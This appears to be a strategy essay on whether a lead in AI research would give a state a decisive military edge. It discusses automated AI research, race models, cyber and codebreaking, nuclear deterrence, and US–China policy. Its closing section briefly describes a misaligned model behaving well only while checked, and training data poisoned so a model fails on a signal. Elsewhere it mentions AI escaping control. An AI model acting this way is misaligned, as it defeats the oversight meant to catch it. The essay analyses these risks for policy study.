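Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.

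Cotra raises an initial range of four to nine to roughly ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The same calculation gives only about three if it uses the estimate of 1.4 instead of 2.

Faster research does not necessarily keep getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would go on accelerating without any additional chips or staff. Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The rate of further discovery changes by s per cent directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also raise the models' capability by c per cent, and each extra per cent of capability speeds up discovery by r per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

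s + rc > 1.

In a hypothetical case with s = 0.4 and c = 0.8, r would have to be more than 0.75. If r were lower, AI would still help, but growth would slow over time unless the company kept adding chips and people.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly calculate the actual figure at around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it has been rising. This figure is compatible with METR's doubled pace, because a company can reach a higher speed without continuing to accelerate.

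They also describe how an acceleration could stall. AI may quickly improve some parts of the work until the parts it cannot help with limit further progress. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50 per cent efficient, for instance, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also become much better at research problems with quick, clear answers while improving little at broader work. That possibility matters a great deal for military power, because few problems in a campaign have quick, clear answers.

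### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Coding agents can already write and run experiments, but someone has to decide which ones are worth the computing time. If only people can do that well, they will limit the pace of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement on eight new research problems in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. They kept the problems secret so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted their results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same conditions, and models were measured against the best human attempt at each problem.

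Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models. It used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best humans, though the uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours on average to match a result that took them 40. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

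AI now reaches a good answer much sooner than it used to, but the quality of the best answer it can find in 40 hours has improved much more slowly. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If military power depends on results that a rival cannot reach at all, the slower trend may be more relevant.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component new to the research literature. But they found none in the human submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. They did not test whether AI can choose which problems to work on.

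Jaffe and Sherburn then put the recent trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the forecast chance that better judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last from 51 to 88 per cent. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that AI is getting better at choosing problems as fast as it is at choosing experiments.

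### A laboratory also has to integrate AI

A company that uses its own models for research is integrating them, much as an army or a factory would. It has to change what its researchers do, decide which results they may accept without checking, and divide its chips between customers, training and experiments.

Another calculation by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests how much this reorganisation matters. They add their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model and assume a company in which AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. Progress then sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. The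 same AI model could therefore start a runaway lead at one company but not at another. Probably no company has fully automated its research yet. In an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Even the strongest argument for invention thus depends on integration, though of an unusually easy kind. An AI company's staff are mostly programmers, their work is already on computers, and a failed experiment wastes only some chip time. They often learn within hours whether a change has helped, while an army may have to wait for a war. A company could plausibly reorganise within months around models that armed forces would take years to absorb, and its lead could grow before any military had used them.

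Followers can reorganise their laboratories too. A company whose model is a few months older than the leader's could make up some of the difference by letting AI run more of its research. It would still need computing power for the experiments, and Chinese companies have much less of that than American ones.

### When leads fade and when they compound

A lead could also widen through the economy, even if AI never improved itself. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines its title term as a situation in which the differences between leader and follower keep growing and the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position. By this definition, a country gains the advantage when feedback in the economy becomes strong enough, not when it builds a particular model.

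Besides self-improving AI, RAND describes two feedback loops. In one, people's use of AI produces data that the developer can use to build better AI. In the other, revenue from AI pays for infrastructure that rivals cannot easily match.

Nobody knows how strong these feedback loops will be, so RAND ran its simulation over a wide range of assumptions. The results fell into two groups. In one, the spread of technology and the difficulty of moving capital into new uses reduced the early lead, and the follower caught up. In the other, feedback passed a critical level and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small than by trying to stop the leader later.

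One can see why there is a critical level by adding feedback to Gan's simple model of copying. Suppose leader and follower would make equal progress by themselves, but each month the leader gains a further share φ of its existing lead G, while copying closes a share δ. Then

dG/dt = (φ − δ)G.

In Gan's example, δ is 0.133. The gap halves every 21 months if φ is 0.10 and doubles every 15 months if φ is 0.18. These values of φ are invented, but they show that two analysts could agree on the size of today's lead, disagree only slightly about the feedback, and predict opposite outcomes.

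The feedback loop that runs on data from deployment favors countries that use AI widely as well as those that invent it. A country with slightly weaker models but many more users might collect more of the useful data, and its advantage could grow instead of the research leader's. The United States leads in research but not in the share of its people who use AI, although its companies also receive data from customers worldwide. For military AI, the most useful data would come from operations, so a force that has already deployed its systems has another advantage.

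An economic lead also takes time to become a military one, because the leader has to buy weapons and train crews to use them. A rival that is falling behind economically could therefore remain dangerous for years.

### Capabilities that need little reorganising

A short lead may be enough if a capability is useful almost immediately. For example, a state with a model like Claude Mythos Preview can look for a way into an enemy's computers without raising new units or building supply lines. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had arrived about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

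Attackers need less organisation than defenders, who have to install each repair on every affected machine. A state with a secret lead of seven months could therefore do a lot of damage before others were ready. Defeating a country that way would be harder. The state would have to disable many important systems at about the same time, and its other forces would have to exploit the confusion before engineers restored the systems. That would take ordinary military planning and coordination.

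Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, regards cyberattack as the most plausible area in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would far outperform people. AGI is AI at least as capable as people across nearly all mental work. But Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that cyberattacks by AGI could leave an enemy defenceless. No cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. However, Weisiger wrote this before Mythos Preview, and the failures of human hackers are weak evidence of what a much better attacker could do.

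His other point is stronger. States keep some critical systems off outside networks, and intelligence alone provides no reliable way to reach them. The Stuxnet worm did reach one such system at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on a USB stick, but the operation took years to prepare.

Codebreaking might need even less reorganisation. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

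A state that could secretly break a widely used cipher would benefit at once, because it could read messages it had already intercepted and stored. AI could also do much of the translating and sorting that occupied thousands of people at Bletchley Park. The state would still need access to the traffic, which only a few intelligence agencies have on a large scale, and a way to get the results to commanders without revealing their source.

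Such an advantage would probably not last as long as Britain's did against Enigma. The German navy investigated its cipher's security more than once during the war and wrongly judged it safe, but a rival whose AI model is a few months behind may find the same weakness as the leader on its own. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December 2026 that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Still, replacing a cipher throughout a government takes a long time, so a leader might benefit for some time after its rivals learned of the problem.

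### How large would the lead have to be?

*Superintelligence Strategy* and Aschenbrenner's essays treat being first as important. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether a slight lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might well defeat a rival that had only today's models, but it does not follow that being any single step ahead would be enough to defeat a rival. If capability levels were numbered, a decisive advantage might require AI at level 30 while the rival is at level 15, and a rival at level 29 might be able to defend itself.

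The numbers 30 and 15 are only an illustration, but Gan's model gives an idea of what would produce such a gap. If one level is a month of the leader's progress at its old pace, a six-month lead is six levels. In Gan's example, the follower gets about 80 per cent of its progress by copying. If the leader's research doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and the follower's own research did not, the gap would grow towards 13.5 levels and then stop, because a wider gap leaves the follower more to copy.

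The lead measured in time would hardly change, since the leader would now cover 13.5 levels in less than seven months. The gap in capability can therefore more than double while the research lead looks steady at six or seven months. If the leader also kept its models and methods completely secret, copying would stop and the gap would pass 15 levels in about five months.

Secrecy on that scale would be hard to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of computer security, in which only the highest could stop the best-resourced state attackers. Outside experts generally put AI companies at levels two to three, and moving up to four or five would take longer than a few months. A follower could steal the leader's model and close most of the gap at once, if it had the chips and skill to run it. This objection is somewhat weaker if progress is very fast, because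 a stolen model would become outdated sooner and the follower would have to keep stealing new ones.

A rival could also respond without catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state facing imminent domination would consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres, which could halt the work there almost immediately. But the rival would have to realise in time what was happening. METR's team had data from inside Anthropic, and its estimate still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a foreign intelligence service might easily miss a sudden acceleration, or might mistakenly detect one and prompt a needless attack.

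Whether the leader can get far enough ahead depends on how fast and how secretly it improves. The doubts raised in *Against racing to AGI* are strong if progress continues at roughly its present pace and models keep leaking out. They would be much weaker if AI began to improve itself inside a company that had learned to keep secrets.

### Enemies, factories and nuclear weapons

Weisiger asks more generally what a state could do in a war if it alone had AGI. He first considers superior intelligence. An enemy can protect itself against a cleverer opponent by being unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to choose which of two mountain passes to guard, even a perfect attacker will run into the guards half the time. Weisiger points out that the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940 was a gamble for a similar reason. AI could have identified the attack as Germany's best gamble, but could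 not have made it safe.

This works only while the attacker cannot see which pass the defender has chosen. AI that could pick out hidden troops from satellite pictures, radio signals and drone footage would remove much of that uncertainty. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger against AI that improves only planning than against AI that also improves detection.

Weisiger accepts that AI could overwhelm local defences with swarms of drones by acting faster than any human, but he expects the enemy to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jammers and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage also becomes the other side's main target, and few systems survive for long against modern firepower. The force with the better AI would therefore need a constant supply of new machines, and its factories would limit what it could achieve.

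Rapid AI progress would weaken the point about adaptation. Engineers in Ukraine can answer a new device within weeks, but that may be too slow against an opponent that changes its tactics every day. Rapid progress would weaken the point about supply less, because better software does not by itself produce motors, explosives or batteries any faster, and even very capable AI would need time to build and equip new factories. A follower with much greater industrial capacity, as China has in drones, could survive a period of inferior AI if it had enough machines to absorb the losses.

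Weisiger's most important objection to the idea of a decisive advantage concerns nuclear weapons. He thinks no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear rival while weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single successful retaliatory strike could cause intolerable harm. The disarming attack would have to be nearly perfect. If the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With a 99.99 per cent chance for each, it rises to about 97 per cent.

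The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, but AI might find a single weakness that disables many weapons at once, such as one in the system that transmits launch orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take seriously the possibility that AI could locate missiles and submarines well enough to make a first strike tempting. But a leader could hardly test such a capability without revealing it, and would have to rely on it completely the first time it was used. Faster research would do little to solve this problem. A rival that feared a first strike could also disperse its weapons or keep them ready to launch at short notice, which would make accidental war more likely.

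Weisiger adds that even victory on the battlefield may not bring the political result a government wants. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it preferred. Even its atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin. These examples are good evidence that military superiority does not bring obedience on every issue. They are less reassuring about a state seeking world domination, because it might be willing to use all its power, and the United States was not willing to do so in any of these cases.

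The leader would also have to change its own forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, considers how AI could affect the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. It recommends that the American armed forces look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers, deception, resilience against cyberattack and mission command, in which commanders set an aim and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. It concludes that the armed forces might have to change important parts of how they traditionally operate.

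Using weapons in large numbers would be an especially big change for forces that have long preferred a few expensive aircraft and ships. The US would have to buy different weapons, find somewhere to store them and train units to keep fighting as they lose many of them. A better AI model could help plan this, but the Pentagon knew what it wanted from Replicator and still fell far short of it.

AI could eventually make some of this reorganisation unnecessary. If it commanded a force made up mostly of machines, there would be few officers to retrain, and the force could adopt a new doctrine as soon as it received new software. Burdette and colleagues' conclusion would then matter much less. But a government would first have to build the machines and decide to put them under AI control. If that took two years, a rival six months behind in research would have time to build a similar force.

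## If integration decides, do states race less?

A government that expects a six-month lead in AI research to settle its rivalry with another state has good reason to hurry, even if its AI is less safe as a result. If it expects the advantage to go to whoever uses AI best, six months matter less, and it can test its systems more carefully. But it might rush deployment instead. Most formal models of AI races can't be used to compare these cases, because they assume that whoever builds the AI first wins. They still show what makes racers hurry, and researchers can then change the assumption about who wins.

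### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

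Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 would lower the risk to 40 per cent.

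More information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. When enmity is low, public information is sometimes safer than private information.

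### When a small lead settles less

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if m is 10.

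More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Decisiveness also determines whether public information about capabilities makes a race safer. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less hard if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is high, public information is safer than private as long as m is below 6. Above that, the added danger in close races outweighs the benefit in uneven ones.

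They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this to be very unlikely. The example fits the model, but the United States would have hurried anyway because it had entered the war in December 1941.

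If integration largely decides who gains from AI, a small research lead should change the final outcome only slightly. States would then have less reason to cut back on safety to win the research race.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

Gan (2026) tries to measure what makes competing AI companies hurry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the main example, three companies start with AI that automates software engineering for AI research and develop it until it surpasses top human experts in every field. When they race, they spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

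A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later gains, 0.25 per cent in the example. The first term is 0.75 per cent, three times r, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the second term, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this term adds 7.5 per cent, so the desire to beat the others accounts for most of the total.

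Halving π to 0.25 lowers the required reduction from about 8.3 to 4.5 per cent. The companies then use only 8.4 per cent of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 48.7 per cent. Halving κ has the same effect because only the product of π and κ matters, so a smaller prize for being first and a less decisive race are interchangeable here.

The size of this effect depends heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chooses κ so that the companies spend half their computing power on research. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the extra danger from racing, compared with 65 per cent in the main example. Both figures are averages, because the share depends on which cause is removed first. The model also describes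 companies seeking profit, and states that fear for their survival might respond much less to a smaller prize.

### What happens if the prize is split?

In Gan's model, the part of the value that does not go to the winner is shared equally. If integration matters, states will compete for that part too. In a hypothetical example, two equal states compete for a prize of 100. A share q goes to the first inventor and the rest, 1 − q, to the best integrator. If both states are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning each part, so its expected winnings are 50.

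A state can rush its research, which raises its chance of inventing first to 70 per cent but adds a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize for both states. It can also rush deployment by skipping safety tests, which raises its chance of being the best integrator to 70 per cent, with the same added risk. The table shows what a state can expect if its rival stays careful.

| Inventor's share (q) | Rush research | Rush deployment | Rush both |
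|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| 0.2 | 48.6 | 59.4 | 56.7 |

When the inventor takes everything, rushing research gains the state 13 points. The gain falls to 4 if the prize is split evenly, and becomes a loss of 1.4 if the inventor gets only a fifth. But rushing deployment gains the state more as the inventor's share falls. With an even split, the state does best by rushing both, and its risk of causing a disaster is 19 per cent, almost twice what it would accept if the inventor took everything. Splitting the prize can therefore make the world more dangerous, even though it reduces the gain from rushing research.

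The rush moves to deployment only if skipping tests makes a force integrate AI sooner. If it doesn't, a state that skips them can expect 45 instead of 50, so it has no reason to. The example also makes both kinds of rush equally dangerous. A badly tested targeting system could kill many people, but it is less likely to ruin both states than a superintelligence that escapes control. That lower risk would make rushing deployment more tempting, though each rush would probably do less harm.

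### Why integration might calm the race

Integration has no single finish line, which is one reason to expect less haste. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compares a short race for one final prize with a very long one in which developers care more about what they earn in each round. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. In the short race, developers skip them when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, although all would be better off if all were careful. In the long race, at some low levels of risk, developers are instead more careful than is best for society.

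The long race is safer partly because customers may find out that a product is unsafe and refuse to use it. Armed forces can hide failures more easily, and soldiers often cannot refuse the equipment they get, so this result is stronger evidence about civilian AI than about military AI.

Another reason is that followers can recover. A state that integrates AI slowly can copy what works elsewhere and improve, whereas one that loses the race to a decisive weapon may never get a second chance. Gan's model includes an extreme case in which every company publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, AI research takes some months to spread, so some competition remains.

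Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two superpowers either pause work on superintelligence or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The less the winner gains over the loser, the less terrible a catastrophe has to seem for both to prefer pausing. Racing is most tempting when the two are almost level. Since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, it may be easier to change how much the winner gains than how close the race is.

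Integration should also give states less reason for a preventive attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's model of a strong state watching a weaker one develop a new weapon. The estimated time until the weapon was ready predicted preventive war better than the existence of the programme did. A superintelligence project might have a completion date, and bombing a few data centres might delay it, whereas an army that is gradually retraining its officers and connecting its data has neither a completion date nor a comparable target.

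Such attacks may be unlikely even against a superintelligence project. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that both leading countries have nuclear weapons and that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might take the risk if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Integration reduces the danger only if governments believe the rival would still need years to turn such progress into military power.

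### Why it might only change the race

A race to integrate AI can also continue because it has no finish line. A state that has won a race to invent something can stop, but armed forces never finish integrating AI because the models and the enemy keep changing. Danger alone may not end such a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers companies that remain exposed to a technology's risk even after they stop advancing it. These companies stop when each further step increases the risk. If the risk is severe but constant, stopping does not make them safer, so they carry on. Armed forces that already depend on imperfect AI might reason the same way about the next deployment.

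Deployments are also easier to see than research, and rivals may imitate them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Each round, players chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff but increased the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

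The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the evidence for imitation is stronger. Both findings are exploratory, and generals with staffs and budgets may behave differently from people playing a short game.

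In theory, visible deployments could calm a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when a race is not very decisive, and a race to integrate AI may well be like that. But other states can usually see only that a force has deployed a system, and rarely how well it works. They might learn that 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil and conclude that they are far behind, although that figure is weak evidence of fighting strength.

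The fear of falling behind for good is probably the strongest reason to doubt that states would race less if advantage came from integration. Followers can recover only if leads fade, but a force that deploys early could collect data that improve its AI and so extend its lead, as in RAND's simulations of economic feedback. The race to integrate would then be decisive too, and a slow starter that believed this would treat every month of delay as a permanent loss, even if it had access to models as good as its rival's.

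### What are China and the United States racing for?

China's public AI policy is mainly about wide use. Its AI Plus programme sets targets for adoption but none for superintelligence. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not openly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. The technology industry does much of the lobbying, and it benefits when governments see its products as vital to national security.

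There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan to develop superintelligence, with about $53 billion of investment. The following month, a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. But a company's plan is not necessarily its government's, and executives often make ambitious announcements to attract investors.

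The Chinese armed forces also seem to be concentrating on using AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes were the main suppliers, but many newer firms also won contracts. This is decent evidence that China is moving civilian AI into its armed forces. It is weaker evidence about whether China is pursuing superintelligence, because a secret research programme would not appear in public contract notices.

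China may also emphasise use because it cannot easily win at research. It has much less AI computing power than the United States, and a country in that position benefits from spreading the use of the models it already has. If that is the reason, its priorities could change once it had enough chips. Its present behaviour therefore does not show how much its leaders value being first.

The United States is pursuing both invention and integration. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats the speed of fielding AI as decisive. Working on integration has evidently not made American leaders less concerned about research. The hypothetical state with an evenly split prize also did best by rushing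 both.

American policy is less consistent than these statements suggest. The government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and now allows China to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help build it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race. Commercial interests may explain the sales, but the sales still show that officials do not always make being first their top priority.

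### Making it less valuable to be first

If states race because of the expected value of being first, a government could try to lower that value. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that being first is already worth less than supporters of racing think. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The developer could also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

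Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. The split-prize example can show both. With q at 1 and a 10 per cent risk of disaster from each state that rushes research, a state does better by rushing whatever the other state does, so the example is a prisoner's dilemma. If that risk is 30 per cent instead, a state with a careful rival can expect 49 if it rushes and 50 if it holds back. Against a rival that rushes, it can expect 24.5 if it rushes too and 21 if it holds back. Each state would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, which makes the example a trust dilemma.

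If the inventor's share also falls to a half, the state no longer needs that trust to hold back on research. If the rival is careful, the state can expect 50 by holding back and 42 by rushing. If the rival rushes, it can expect 28 by holding back and 24.5 by rushing. This is the best case for the view that states race less when integration decides, but it requires both a smaller prize and a high risk that both governments take seriously.

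*The Manhattan Trap* is less convincing on how states could build trust. It assumes that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI and that the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. The strongest models now come from companies that sell them to ordinary customers and train them in commercial data centres. A treaty would have to restrict some of these companies' work while allowing the rest.

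The argument also doesn't rule out racing for reasons other than a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that if AI spread gradually through economies, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, other states could probably keep up militarily. That would reduce the danger of a preventive attack, but a government might still hurry to deploy AI for its ordinary benefits.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes lowering the value of being first by preparing to withstand a rival's lead. The idea comes from measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A rival that reached AGI first would then gain less from attacking,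 and the United States would have less to fear from coming second.

The rideout strategy needs no treaty, which is a considerable advantage over a pause. However, it does little to ease China's fear of an American lead. Chinese officials might even see the countermeasures as preparation for an attack, since a state that can neutralise its rival's weapons is freer to use its own. The strategy would have a greater calming effect if both countries became more resilient.

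Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries compete over the long run for the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that recovers quickly from failures has an advantage, so its government has a selfish reason to invest in resilience even if its rival does not.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead proposes deterring racing with the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This makes trying to be first riskier but does not reduce the benefit of succeeding. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The sabotage plan would be easier to justify if being first were decisive, since otherwise the threats would risk war over an advantage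 that did not exist.

### Racing on a mistaken belief

A state's behaviour depends on what it thinks being first is worth, whether or not it is right. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. Those who expected a large advantage from being first were more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

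The missile race of the 1950s shows how a mistaken belief about a rival's strength can drive a state to race. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, compared with its own forty. It kept building anyway, and by 1965 it had produced more than a thousand.

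The same could happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing for superintelligence now, it may feel forced to start if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way. Evidence that integration matters more would not prevent this unless Chinese leaders thought American leaders believed it too. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Governments cannot yet do this reliably, so in a crisis they would probably have to act on whatever they already believed.

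## Does haste to deploy AI reward safety or punish it?

Whether a rush to deploy AI makes it less safe depends largely on whether the soldiers using it notice when it fails. They soon notice a drone that loses its target or a chatbot that invents supply figures, and stop using it, but they may never notice a fault that is rare or that appears only in circumstances the force has not yet met.

### Faults that users notice and faults they miss

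The people who depend on an AI system can judge fairly well how reliably it does its ordinary job, and they often suffer from its failures themselves. Hidden dangers are harder to judge. The most serious is that a model has misaligned goals, meaning it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Such a model might behave well for as long as people are checking it, so months of good service would be weak evidence that its goals are the intended ones. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that a model fails when it meets a particular signal.

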